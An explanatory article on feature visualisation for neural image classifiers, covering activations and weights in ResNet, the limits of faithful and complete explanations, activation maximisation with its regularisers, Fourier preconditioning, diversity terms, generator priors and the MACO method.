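# Feature visualisation, activation-based explanation of neural networks, and the problem of too much detail

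## Activations, weights and why hidden layers are hard to read

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a long series of multiplications and additions. Programmers set the order of these operations, but most of the numbers used in them come from training, an automatic procedure that adjusts the numbers over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. The trained network often works well, but the people who built it usually cannot explain how. Feature visualisation is one of the main methods for finding out. It shows what an inner part of a network responds to, using real example inputs that researchers pick from a collection or artificial ones that they construct. But a network has so many inner parts that an accurate account of them easily exceeds what a person can take in.

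### One layer of a small image classifier

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes ResNet, whose 18-layer version will serve as an example. The network takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue, and outputs a probability for each of 1,000 classes, such as "Labrador retriever". The calculations in between happen in hidden layers, whose results serve only as input to later layers.

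One of these layers, about two thirds of the way through the network, produces a grid of 14 by 14 positions, each corresponding to a region of the photograph. At every position, the layer applies the same 256 detectors, called channels. The number a channel produces at one position for one photograph is an activation.

To compute an activation, the network takes the 3-by-3 neighbourhood of that position in the preceding layer, which also has 256 channels. It multiplies each of those 2,304 numbers by a weight fixed during training and adds up the products. Leaving aside an intermediate rescaling step, the activation is this sum, or zero if the sum is negative. For example, three inputs of 2, 0 and 1 with weights of 0.5, −1 and −0.3 give an activation of 1 + 0 − 0.3 = 0.7. If the last weight were −3, the sum would be −2 and the activation would be zero.

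Each of the 256 channels has its own 2,304 weights, so the layer has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights. This number does not depend on the size of the grid, because a channel uses the same weights at every position. The layer also produces 14 × 14 × 256 = 50,176 new activations for each photograph. At one number per second without a break, a person would need almost seven days to read the weights of this single layer and about fourteen hours to read its activations for one photograph.

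Length is only part of the problem. The input photograph also has exactly 50,176 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, yet anyone can take it in at a glance because the pixels have a known meaning and a familiar arrangement. Nobody knows in advance what, say, channel 41 of a hidden layer stands for, so a reader can't interpret an activation of 0.7 in that channel.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) pictures a layer's activations as a cube, with position along two axes and channels along the third. A single cell is one neuron at one position, and a whole channel is, in the example, a map of 196 numbers. The word "unit" covers both. The values of all the channels at one position form an activation vector, a list of 256 numbers. Working with GoogLeNet, another image classifier, Olah and colleagues paired every activation with a picture of what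 its neuron responds to, and some of the pictures resembled familiar things such as a floppy ear or a dog's snout. The pictures give the numbers a meaning but don't reduce the number of items to look at. Olah and colleagues found that tens of thousands of neurons were "simply too much information" for a useful display, and that even the hundreds of channels could overwhelm a user.

### Three barriers to reading the weights

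A network's activations change with each photograph, but its weights stay the same and, together with the operations, determine everything the network does. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare the weights to the machine instructions of a compiled program, which someone without the source code has to reverse-engineer. They remark that neuroscientists would greatly value this kind of access to a brain, while researchers who study artificial networks already have it but seldom look at weights beyond the first layer. They attribute this neglect to three barriers.

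One problem with reading weights is the lack of context. A positive weight from channel 41 to channel 7 of the next layer means that a response in channel 41 increases the response in channel 7, but this isn't useful until we know what the two channels respond to.

Channels also influence the output and each other indirectly. A channel affects the final label only through the layers that follow, and two channels with no weight between them may still interact strongly through a third. ResNet complicates this further because He and colleagues built it with shortcuts that add the input of each small block of layers directly to the block's output. Voss and colleagues deal with indirect influence by multiplying the weights along the route, ignoring the step that sets negative sums to zero. They used this method in GoogLeNet to show that one unit, fed by several detectors that distinguish black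 and white from colour, responds to an absence of colour in the centre of its region.

The shortcut of multiplying the weights along each route and adding the products can also be misleading. Suppose unit A feeds unit B with a weight of 2 and unit C with a weight of −2, and B and C each feed unit D with a weight of 1. The products are 2 and −2, which add up to zero and suggest that A has no influence on D. But B and C may be active on different occasions, so a rise in A raises D when only B is active and lowers D when only C is active. Voss and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in units that respond to boundaries between finely and coarsely patterned areas.

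The number of weights is another difficulty. Researchers usually look at the largest ones, as Voss and colleagues do. In the ResNet layer, a diagram that showed a channel's weights from ten of its 256 input channels would contain 90 numbers out of 2,304, or less than 4 per cent. Besides the large weights, a channel tends to have a long tail of small ones. Voss and colleagues write that they do not know how much of the network's behaviour depends on that tail. They suspect that it could matter because some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

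The first layer has none of these three difficulties. Its inputs are the red, green and blue values of the pixels, so their meaning is known and no other layer comes in between. In the 18-layer ResNet, each first-layer channel has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights, which can be shown as a colour picture seven pixels wide, and there are only 64 such pictures. The weights of a channel with 256 inputs cannot be shown this way, because a colour picture has only three values per pixel.

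Feature visualisation supplies the missing context for deeper layers. Someone who reverse-engineers a program soon starts naming the values in its registers, and Voss and colleagues describe feature visualisations as, in effect, automatic variable names for neurons. A weight becomes readable once there is a picture for the neuron at each end of the connection. For a unit in GoogLeNet that responds to cars, they made a picture for each position in the grid of incoming weights. The pictures showed car windows in the upper part and wheels below, a rough rule that can't be read from the raw numbers. Voss and colleagues warn that a single picture per position fails where the position responds to several very different things.

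### A complete description without understanding

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that someone who could recite all of a network's weights would still not understand it. After training, researchers have a complete description of the network, in the sense that they have every weight and elementary operation and can compute any activation. Yet neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they know can explain how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the numbers. By contrast, the code that defines such a network and lets it learn takes fewer than 100 lines, and students come to understand it in a course.

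Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difference to compactness. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a list for Go, and any small set of rules leaves out much that would improve a player's game. Lillicrap and Kording expect image recognition to resemble Go, because the world is full of details that don't follow from any general principle. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. ImageNet is the photo collection also used to train ResNet. At the time of their paper, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on it below about 100,000 numbers, and people could not read the compressed versions either.

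Part of this argument describes how practitioners felt in 2019. Lillicrap and Kording allow that an ImageNet network may one day become understandable, perhaps through an "intermediate language" in which a programmer could write a working classifier instead of training one. Their argument also concerns whole networks, so a single unit could still have a short, accurate explanation, and the car detector is a plausible example. But the argument makes it doubtful that a handful of such explanations would add up to an understanding of the network, for the same reason that the long tail of small weights is worrying.

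More recent theory has the same difficulty in another form. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation of a circuit (a part of a network that does a particular job) as a more abstract model whose output stays within a set error of the circuit's. Because this definition requires only accuracy, every circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, with no error. The paper calls this the trivial interpretation and concedes that it is not very useful.

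### Faithful, complete and comprehensible

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes, and complete if it leaves out nothing that affects the result. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta and colleagues (2022) describe these two properties as "nothing but the truth" and "the whole truth". They list an explanation's size separately and say it matters because human cognition is limited. An explanation is comprehensible if a person can understand it and use it, for instance to predict what the network will do with a new photograph.

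If the ResNet labels a photograph "Labrador retriever", the full list of weights, operations and activations is a faithful and complete explanation, but nobody can understand it. A simpler explanation is that channel 41 responded to a floppy ear, which raised the score for "Labrador retriever". This is easy to understand and may well be faithful, but it is incomplete if any of the other 255 channels contributed. An explanation that the animal looks friendly is even easier to understand, but it probably has nothing to do with the computation.

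Not all authors use the words this way. In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) call a description complete when it is accurate, and more complete when it lets people anticipate more situations. They agree that revealing all the operations and parameters always gives a perfectly complete explanation, and that the most accurate explanations are hard for people to interpret. They would therefore judge a method across the whole range from most interpretable to most complete.

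A reader cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful to a model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They observe that anyone able to judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and need no explanation. Even if an explanation helps people perform a task, it may not be faithful. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer, but picks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had no connection with the model's computation. Confusing plausibility with faithfulness can do harm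 if, for example, a judge relies on a convincing but false account of why a program rated a defendant likely to reoffend.

Jacovi and Goldberg also think no simplified explanation can be strictly faithful, since an approximation loses information and must be wrong for some inputs. They propose that researchers measure how faithful an explanation is, but there is no settled way to do this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that existing tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary between tasks and models.

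One common way to test a circuit is to switch units off. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) does this in a language model designed to be sparse, with a circuit of 11 neurons that affects the probability of the word "eat". The model still gave the word 95 per cent of its original probability when every neuron outside the circuit was set to zero, and 20 per cent when only the 11 neurons were. For a perfect circuit, these figures would be 100 and 0. The 11 neurons are therefore nearly sufficient, but something outside them can produce part of the same result. The explanation is impressively short, but it covers only one word's probability, in a network whose design favours short explanations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that a circuit that accounts for average behaviour may miss a pathway that becomes active only on unusual inputs, and that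 a faithful circuit may be too large to understand.

### A unit, a layer or a single decision

What an explanation must include depends on whether it covers a unit, a layer or a decision. Explaining a unit means identifying which of all possible inputs give it a high activation and which do not. Explaining a layer means describing the information its channels carry together, which can be more than the network's task would suggest. Gilpin and colleagues cite work in which a simple additional model could tell bird species apart using the output of a hidden layer from a network trained to classify objects. Explaining a decision means showing why one particular input, such as a photograph, received its label, which depends on the activations that input produced and their effect in later layers.

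Knowing what a unit responds to does not show whether it affected a particular decision. Channel 41 may respond reliably to floppy ears and still have had no influence on the label of a particular photograph. Olah and colleagues estimate a unit's influence by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the output score rises as that activation increases. An activation of 3 with a rate of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to the score. With a rate of zero, the same activation contributes nothing, even though the picture that describes the unit is the same. Olah and colleagues call this method a fairly simple approximation and doubt that any current method of this kind is quite right.

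Feature visualisation mainly explains units. It can use existing photographs or activation maximisation, which alters an image step by step to increase a chosen activation.

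## How an image is built to excite a chosen unit

### Searching a collection of photographs

The simplest way to find out what channel 41 of the ResNet layer responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and sort them by the channel's highest activation on each one. Researchers commonly look at the top nine. The results are real photographs, and the search can cover a unit's whole range of responses. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows photographs with low and middling activations alongside those with the highest.

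Searching a collection of photographs for those that strongly activate a unit cannot separate what causes the activation from what accompanies the cause. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) points out that if a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a unit, the photograph does not show whether the unit responds to the bird or to the branch. More photographs won't help if the birds in the collection usually sit on branches.

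An image built from scratch can help isolate what excites a unit, because in principle it contains only patterns that raise the unit's activation. *Feature Visualization* compares such images with the photographs that most excite each of four units in GoogLeNet. For one unit, the photographs show baseballs, but the built image shows stripes. For the other three, the built images suggest that the units respond to snouts rather than animal faces, fluffiness rather than clouds, and sky rather than buildings.

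Nguyen and colleagues also built images to make a captioning network output a sentence about a bird sitting on a branch. The images contained branches and trees but no birds. When the researchers edited the bird out of a real photograph, the network's caption still mentioned one. A search for photographs that produced that caption could easily have returned birds on branches and hidden the mistake.

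The top nine photographs can also be too uniform to show everything a channel responds to. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that displays a network's activations live while the user holds things up to a webcam. The top nine photographs for one channel were all of human faces, but the channel also responded to a cat and to photographs of lions. Another channel's top nine showed only dogs' faces, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket. The images Yosinski and colleagues built to excite this second channel partly showed the flowers.

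### Changing the image instead of choosing one

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced activation maximisation after noticing that nothing restricts the search to existing images. The aim is to find the image x for which a chosen activation a(x) is as high as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. The procedure has five steps:

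1. Start with an image of random noise or uniform grey.
2. Run it through the network and record the chosen activation.
3. Compute the gradient, which states for every number in the image how fast the activation would rise if that number increased.
4. Multiply the gradient by a small step size and add the result to the image.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation reaches a set value, stops rising noticeably, or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

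An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, but a single backward pass through the network computes how fast the unit's activation changes with each of them. Activation maximisation uses these rates to adjust the image, whereas training uses the same kind of backward pass to adjust the weights while the images stay fixed.

For example, a unit's activation might be max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two pixels relative to the average, so negative values are darker than average. This activation can grow without limit as x₁ rises and x₂ falls, so the search subtracts a penalty of ½(x₁² + x₂²), which grows as the pixels move away from the average.

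Wherever the unit is active, the gradient of the activation minus the penalty is (2 − x₁, −1 − x₂). At a starting image of (0.1, 0), this is (1.9, −1). With a step size of 0.5, the search adds (0.95, −0.5) and arrives at (1.05, −0.5). The following rounds go on in the same way:

| Round | Image with penalty | Activation | Activation minus penalty | Image without penalty | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
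| 0 | (0.1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.195 | (0.1, 0) | 0.2 |
| 1 | (1.05, −0.5) | 2.6 | 1.92 | (1.1, −0.5) | 2.7 |
| 2 | (1.525, −0.75) | 3.8 | 2.36 | (2.1, −1) | 5.2 |
| 3 | (1.7625, −0.875) | 4.4 | 2.46 | (3.1, −1.5) | 7.7 |
| Limit | (2, −1) | 5 | 2.5 | none | none |

With the penalty, every round halves the remaining distance to (2, −1), where the gradient is zero. If the search stops once a round adds less than 0.01 to the penalised activation, it ends after the fifth round. Without the penalty, every round adds (1, −0.5) to the image and 2.5 to the activation, so the search never ends.

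The final image, (2, −1), has the same values as the unit's weights. Erhan and colleagues note that the best image of a given size for a first-layer unit is always proportional to the unit's weights, so activation maximisation adds something new only in deeper layers.

The starting point can matter even in this small example. At (−0.1, 0), the sum 2x₁ − x₂ is −0.2, so the activation is zero and stays zero under any small change. Its gradient is therefore also zero, which gives the search no direction to move in. Erhan and colleagues maximised the sum that enters a unit, before the network applies the unit's final function. In the example, that sum has the gradient (2, −1) everywhere, so the search could start from any image.

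In a deep network, the gradient changes direction as the image changes, and there may be many images that no small change can improve. Each run of gradient ascent finds only one of them. To see how much the starting image mattered, Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random images for each unit. Their networks worked with handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels) or patches of natural images (12 by 12 pixels). To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, even for units in the third layer, and the patterns mostly activated the unit they were built for.

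This agreement disappeared when they used patches of 20 by 20 pixels. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked so well because digits and tiny patches are simple. Their result therefore gives little reason to think that a unit in an ImageNet classifier has one best image.

### Choosing what to maximise

The chosen activation can belong to a single neuron or to a whole channel. In the ResNet layer, a search for a single neuron would shape only the region of the image that affects that neuron's position. A search for a channel uses all 196 positions together, so the pattern tends to repeat across the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used the channel version for most of their images.

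To excite a whole layer, the search maximises the sum of its squared activations. The slope of a² is 2a, so an activation of 5 influences each change to the image ten times as much as an activation of 0.5, other things being equal. The search therefore strengthens whatever the layer already responds to most. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) applied this method to ordinary photographs. If a cloud slightly resembled a bird, each round made it more birdlike, until a detailed bird appeared in the sky. Maximising early layers added strokes and simple ornaments. Maximising later layers added whole objects, mostly animals because the network's training images were mostly of animals.

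Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka released the code two weeks later in *DeepDream* (2015). Olah and Satyanarayan write in their announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that DeepDream "grew into a small art movement" while they continued the research that led to the 2017 article. The layer objective gives a general impression of how abstract a layer's features are, but it doesn't show what any single channel contributes.

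The search can also maximise the output for a class, such as "dumbbell". In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) believed they were the first to do this with an ImageNet classifier of the type described earlier. They started from an image of zeros, which represents the average image because their network took differences from the average as input. They maximised the class score minus λ times the sum of the squared pixel values, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the same penalty as in the two-pixel example, applied to a full-sized image.

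Images for a class can expose a mistake in what a network has learned. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that their images for "dumbbell" always included a muscular arm. They suggest the network's training photographs may never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. An arm apparently raised the network's score for "dumbbell", even though it isn't part of the object.

A classifier produces a score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Most researchers maximise the score instead of the probability, because the probability of one class also rises when the scores of the others fall. For example, if a network has only two classes, dog and cat, and both score 2, each has a probability of 50 per cent. Raising the dog score to 5 makes the dog probability about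 95 per cent. Lowering the cat score to −1 instead has the same effect, but the image need not look any more like a dog.

Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising both the class score and the class probability, and found that the probability gave less striking images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also got better-looking images from the score. The usual explanation is that the search can raise the probability by lowering the scores of other classes, but they doubt that this fully explains the difference. The probability may simply be harder to maximise. Nguyen and colleagues show that its gradient contains the probability itself as a factor. If all 1,000 classes are equally likely at the start, this factor is 0.001, so the image barely changes at each step.

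Taking the logarithm of the probability removes the factor that slows the search, but still rewards lowering the other scores. This should be enough if slow progress is the only problem. Nguyen and colleagues report that the logarithm works well, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert saw no improvement from an equivalent calculation. These results may be compatible, because Nguyen and colleagues also used a trained model of realistic images, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert agree makes probabilities usable.

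Maximising the score has a disadvantage too, because the resulting image may not show what distinguishes the chosen class from similar ones. Nguyen and colleagues found that an image built for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is also likely to activate the output for "impala", which looks similar. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) still maximises the score, for the traditional reason.

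### Why unconstrained images turn into noise

Without limits on the image, the search usually produces something like coloured static. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a network classifies as "bell pepper" but that no person could recognise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert write that patterns from the real object emerge if the search runs long enough, but that fine noise dominates the result. This noise has a high spatial frequency, meaning its brightness and colour change sharply from one pixel to the next.

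One reason is the number of pixels. Suppose each of the 150,528 numbers in an image changes the activation at a rate of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one number by 0.1 in whichever direction raises the activation adds only 0.001, but changing all of them this way adds about 150. The changes need not form an object or even a smooth patch. Small, coordinated changes like these can also make a network misclassify an ordinary photograph, and researchers call the altered photographs adversarial examples.

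This explains why the search can use noise, but not why the noise is so fine. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert suspect that an important cause is the way networks shrink images from layer to layer. Many layers apply their detectors only at every second position. If a detector is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, it covers every other pixel twice and the pixels in between once. The backward pass adds up the contributions from each placement, so the gradient tends to be stronger at the pixels covered twice. Some layers also keep only the largest activation in a small group, so the gradient passes back only through that activation. Both operations can create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which the search repeatedly adds to the image.

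Yosinski and colleagues offer another explanation, based on measurements of the first layer. The five detectors for the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90, while the five for the finest edges averaged 5.4. A unit in the next layer that combines coarse and fine information would need much larger weights for the weaker, fine-edge signals. The backward pass multiplies by the same weights, so it would favour fine changes to the image. They call this a tentative hypothesis. This effect and the checkerboard effect may both be present.

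The noise is a correct result of searching for any input that strongly activates the unit. Researchers usually want to know only which patterns activate it in images that the network might receive in practice. Every remedy for noise therefore restricts the search or changes its path, so the resulting image depends on the remedy as well as on the network.

### Penalties on fine detail

The penalty that Simonyan and colleagues used discourages extreme pixel values, but it doesn't distinguish fine noise from a smooth pattern. For example, a row of four pixels with the values 1, −1, 1, −1 incurs the same penalty as a row with the values 1, 1, −1, −1, because the squares add up to 4 in both.

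Total variation, a penalty on the differences between neighbouring pixels, does distinguish the rows. The differences in the alternating row are 2, 2 and 2, for a total of 6, while those in the other row are 0, 2 and 0, for a total of 2. Blurring the image during the search can also help. Replacing neighbouring pairs with their averages turns the alternating row into 0, 0, 0 and the other row into 1, 0, −1, which removes the noise but keeps the broad pattern.

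These methods also weaken real edges, which are sharp changes too. A filter that smooths an image but preserves strong edges reduces this problem slightly, according to Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert.

Yosinski and colleagues combined four adjustments that they could apply after each step: shrinking all pixel values slightly, blurring the image, setting the faintest pixels to zero, and setting to zero the pixels that contributed least to the activation. Almost every pixel affects the activation slightly, so without the last two adjustments the search fills the whole image with patterns, even outside the main object. To estimate a pixel's contribution, they multiplied its value by its gradient, added the results for the three colours and ignored the sign. Testing each pixel separately would have required running the whole network once per pixel.

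They tried 300 random combinations of strengths for these adjustments, reviewed the resulting images, and selected four combinations. Their favourite used a very weak shrinkage of 0.0001 and a slight blur every four steps, and did not set any pixels to zero. They report that in nearly every case a person can guess the class from a set of such images. But they chose the settings by looking at the images and picked the published examples by hand. Their report shows that recognisable images exist, but properly testing how much the images help would require people who had no part in selecting them.

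The adjustments also work mainly on small neighbourhoods of pixels. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image for "bell pepper" may contain several scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. The network might respond only to local clues such as shiny green skin, or adding another piece of skin may raise the score more easily than arranging the existing pieces correctly. The image alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Yosinski and colleagues are more optimistic, because some of their beetle images had a coherent structure more than 100 pixels across. Starting from an average photograph or concentrating changes near the centre helps somewhat, but Nguyen and colleagues still see a large gap between the results and real photographs.

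### Random shifts and rotations

Another remedy is to shift, rotate or resize the image slightly at random before each step. A pattern then survives only if it activates the unit across many small changes in position, angle and size.

The checkerboard from the backward pass shows why this works. Its position depends on the network's grid of pixels, not on the contents of the image. Suppose the gradient along a row is 1, −1, 1, −1. If the next round first shifts the image by one pixel, the same gradient becomes −1, 1, −1, 1 relative to the image, and the two contributions cancel. A wheel is still recognisable after a one-pixel shift, so the contributions that build it continue to add up.

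*Feature Visualization* demonstrates the effect with shifts of one pixel, rotations of 5 degrees and enlargements of 10 per cent. Even small transformations are very effective, particularly when combined with a method that reduces high frequencies. Using these transformations assumes that a unit's response should survive them. If a unit responded only to a pattern at one exact position or size, the transformations would tend to hide this.

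### Searching with waves instead of pixels

Researchers can also have the search adjust waves instead of pixels. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, ranging from gradual shifts between light and dark to alternation from one pixel to the next, and the search changes the strength of each wave.

In natural photographs, coarse waves are much stronger than fine ones. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert rescale the waves so that all frequencies carry equal energy, so a step of a given size changes the coarse waves more than the fine ones. The red, green and blue values of a photograph also tend to rise and fall together. Olah and his colleagues measure this relation in the training photographs and use it to define three colour values that vary independently. They call the result a decorrelated space.

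The two-pixel unit illustrates the rescaling. Its inputs can be written as x₁ = m + c and x₂ = m − c, where m is the common brightness of the two pixels and c is the contrast between them. The activation 2x₁ − x₂ becomes m + 3c, so its gradient is three times as large for contrast as for brightness. Replacing m with 3u means that a change in u changes the brightness by three times as much. The activation becomes 3u + 3c, and the gradient is 3 for both variables.

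Leaving out the penalty, a step of size 0.1 now raises u and c by 0.3 each. m therefore rises by 0.9, and together these changes raise x₁ by 1.2 and x₂ by 0.6. The rescaled step brightens both pixels, whereas ordinary gradient ascent would have brightened one and darkened the other. The activation still increases by 1.8.

This kind of rescaling, which mathematicians call preconditioning, doesn't change which image is best. With the penalty included, a search with small enough steps would still end at (2, −1). But a deep network may have many images that no small change can improve, and rescaling can change which of them the search reaches by changing its path.

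It is unclear whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also restricts its results. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mention evidence for both. Ordinary searches keep improving slowly when run for much longer, so they may just need more time. But preconditioning seems to reduce fine patterns even without any of the other remedies. Zhu and Cangelosi make the stronger claim that working with waves inherently suppresses fine noise. However, their method also applies random transformations at every step, so we cannot tell from their images how much of the improvement comes from the waves.

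Zhu and Cangelosi ran this combination for 1,000 steps on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. The convolutional networks, like ResNet, apply the same detectors at every position, while the transformer lets distant parts of an image influence each other directly. The images from all four networks showed red and black spots for "ladybug" and yellow-green clusters for "pineapple", though the transformer's were more diffuse and lacked clear boundaries. The comparison rests on how a few images look, but it shows that the procedure isn't limited to one type of network.

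### The recipe of 2017

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined random transformations with the decorrelated space. Unless they noted otherwise, they built their images in 2,560 steps with Adam, a version of gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each variable, at a learning rate (the basic step size) of 0.05. Before each step, they transformed the image in this order:

1. Add a border of 16 pixels, which prevents artefacts at the edges.
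2. Shift the image by up to 16 pixels.
3. Resize it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the border.

The images are clearer than earlier ones, and this type of search became a standard way to visualise units. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert judged the improvement by eye, and they admit that methods are hard to compare fairly because each has settings that affect its results. A more restrictive approach is to train another model on real photographs and use it to keep the image realistic, but it may then be unclear which details come from the network under study.

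### Building several images for one unit

A single image may show only one of the things that activate a unit. For one unit in GoogLeNet, the image showed eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert built several images that had to differ from each other, some had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges, but all showed fur. The photographs that activated the unit most broadly confirmed that it responded to fur, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

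To make the images differ, the search builds them at the same time and adds a diversity term to its objective. The term compares how the channels of a layer respond to each image. For every pair of channels i and j, it multiplies their activations at each position and adds up the products:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ aₚᵢ · aₚⱼ

Here aₚᵢ is the activation of channel i at position p. The table of all these sums is the Gram matrix, and an entry is large if the two channels are strongly active in the same places. The diversity term then compares the Gram matrices of every two images m and n:

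D = −Σ (Gₘ · Gₙ) / (‖Gₘ‖ ‖Gₙ‖), summed over all m and n with m ≠ n

The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and ‖G‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of G. The fraction is therefore 1 if the entries of two matrices are in the same proportions and 0 if the matrices have nothing in common. Because of the minus sign, maximising D makes the images less alike.

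If a layer has two channels and two positions, one image might give activations of 1 and 2 in the first channel and none in the second. Its Gram matrix then has a 5 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. A second image with activations of 2 and 1 in the first channel has the same matrix, so the fraction is 1 even though the pattern has moved. If the second image instead has those activations only in the second channel, the 5 is in the bottom right corner and the fraction is 0. The diversity term therefore rewards new combinations of features rather than new arrangements of the same ones.

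With this term, one unit produced four kinds of curve, and another produced several kinds of ball. But pushing the images to differ can also add irrelevant details, such as eyes, or separate the images in unnatural ways. For example, the search has no reason to put a football in one image and a golf ball in another, even if a person might want that division. Nguyen and colleagues ask how different the images should be and how to measure the difference, and there is no obvious answer. Another approach is to sort real photographs into groups and start a separate search from the average of each group. This gives more natural divisions, although they again depend on what the collection contains.

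Some units, called polysemantic, respond to things with no common theme. The images built for unit 55 in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4e showed cats, foxes and cars. In the earlier example, dogs' fur explained both the eyes and the curves, but no similar feature seems to connect animal faces with car bodies. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert conclude that individual neurons may not be the right parts to interpret. They also built images for directions that combine many channels. Randomly chosen directions often seemed meaningful, but less often than single neurons.

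The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows images for every channel in GoogLeNet, including another unit of this kind, which responds to turtle shells and fretted instruments. The images become harder to interpret towards the end of the network. In layer 5b they are mostly "nonsensical collages", and a reader usually needs both a set of diverse images and the photographs that most activate the unit to identify a subject.

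## Keeping the images natural without losing what the unit responds to

Blurring the image, shifting it randomly and rescaling the waves that compose it all restrict the search using general rules about images. These rules often aren't enough on larger and newer networks, where the images again fill with fine noise or one repeated pattern. Stricter rules make the images easier to recognise, but also determine more of what they contain.

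In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues express the conflict as a product of two probabilities:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

Here p(x) is the probability of the image x among natural images, and p(y|x) is the probability that the network under study gives to class y for that image. Each step of the search follows the gradients of log p(y|x) and log p(x), each with its own step size, and adds a little random noise. Without the gradient of log p(x), the search tends to produce an image that looks like static. If that gradient dominates, the result looks like a photograph but has little to do with the class. Nobody has a formula for p(x), so every method needs a substitute, whose errors end up in the image.

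### A generator trained on photographs

One substitute is a generator, a second neural network that draws images. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used one in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. They trained it to rebuild photographs from the activations those photographs produced in a late layer of CaffeNet, an eight-layer ImageNet classifier. Each rebuilt image had to resemble the original, produce similar activations, and fool another network that was learning to tell real photographs from generated ones.

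To visualise a unit, the search changes the code instead of the pixels. It maximises a(G(c)) − λ‖c‖, where G(c) is the image generated from the code c, ‖c‖ is the length of the code, and λ is 0.005. Changing the code alters many pixels together, and the search can reach only images that the generator can produce.

The results looked far more realistic than earlier ones and often showed a whole object instead of scattered pieces. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that CaffeNet's output layer captures the overall shape of objects, and argued that this shape does not come from the generator. But other results show the generator's influence. The images were best for CaffeNet itself, worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet, although the greater depth of those networks may also have hampered the search. Faces came out badly even for units that respond to faces. According to the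 2019 survey, the images also have limited diversity and resemble the nine photographs that most activate the unit.

The generator also makes it harder to tell what a unit responds to. Nguyen and colleagues take the grass in an image generated for the "lawn mower" unit as evidence that the unit responds to grass, but a generator trained on photographs may add grass because mowers usually stand on it.

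### Fixing the strength of the waves

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) consider it impossible to separate the generator's contribution from the network's, so they looked for a weaker constraint. They first applied the 2017 wave-based method to a vision transformer and found that the resulting images had much more energy in fine waves than photographs do. They did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG.

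Every wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is the position of its crests. When the crests of many waves coincide, they form an edge or a bright spot. The same waves with scattered crests produce a texture without objects. People recognise objects mainly by phase, so Fel and colleagues fix the magnitudes and let the search change only the phases. They call the method MACO, for magnitude-constrained optimisation:

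φ* = argmax over φ of E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))))]

The list r contains the average magnitude of each wave over the ImageNet photographs, and φ contains the phases. F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, τ is a random transformation, and E is the average over such transformations. The search adjusts half as many numbers as before, needs no penalty, and needs only two kinds of transformation, random crops and added noise.

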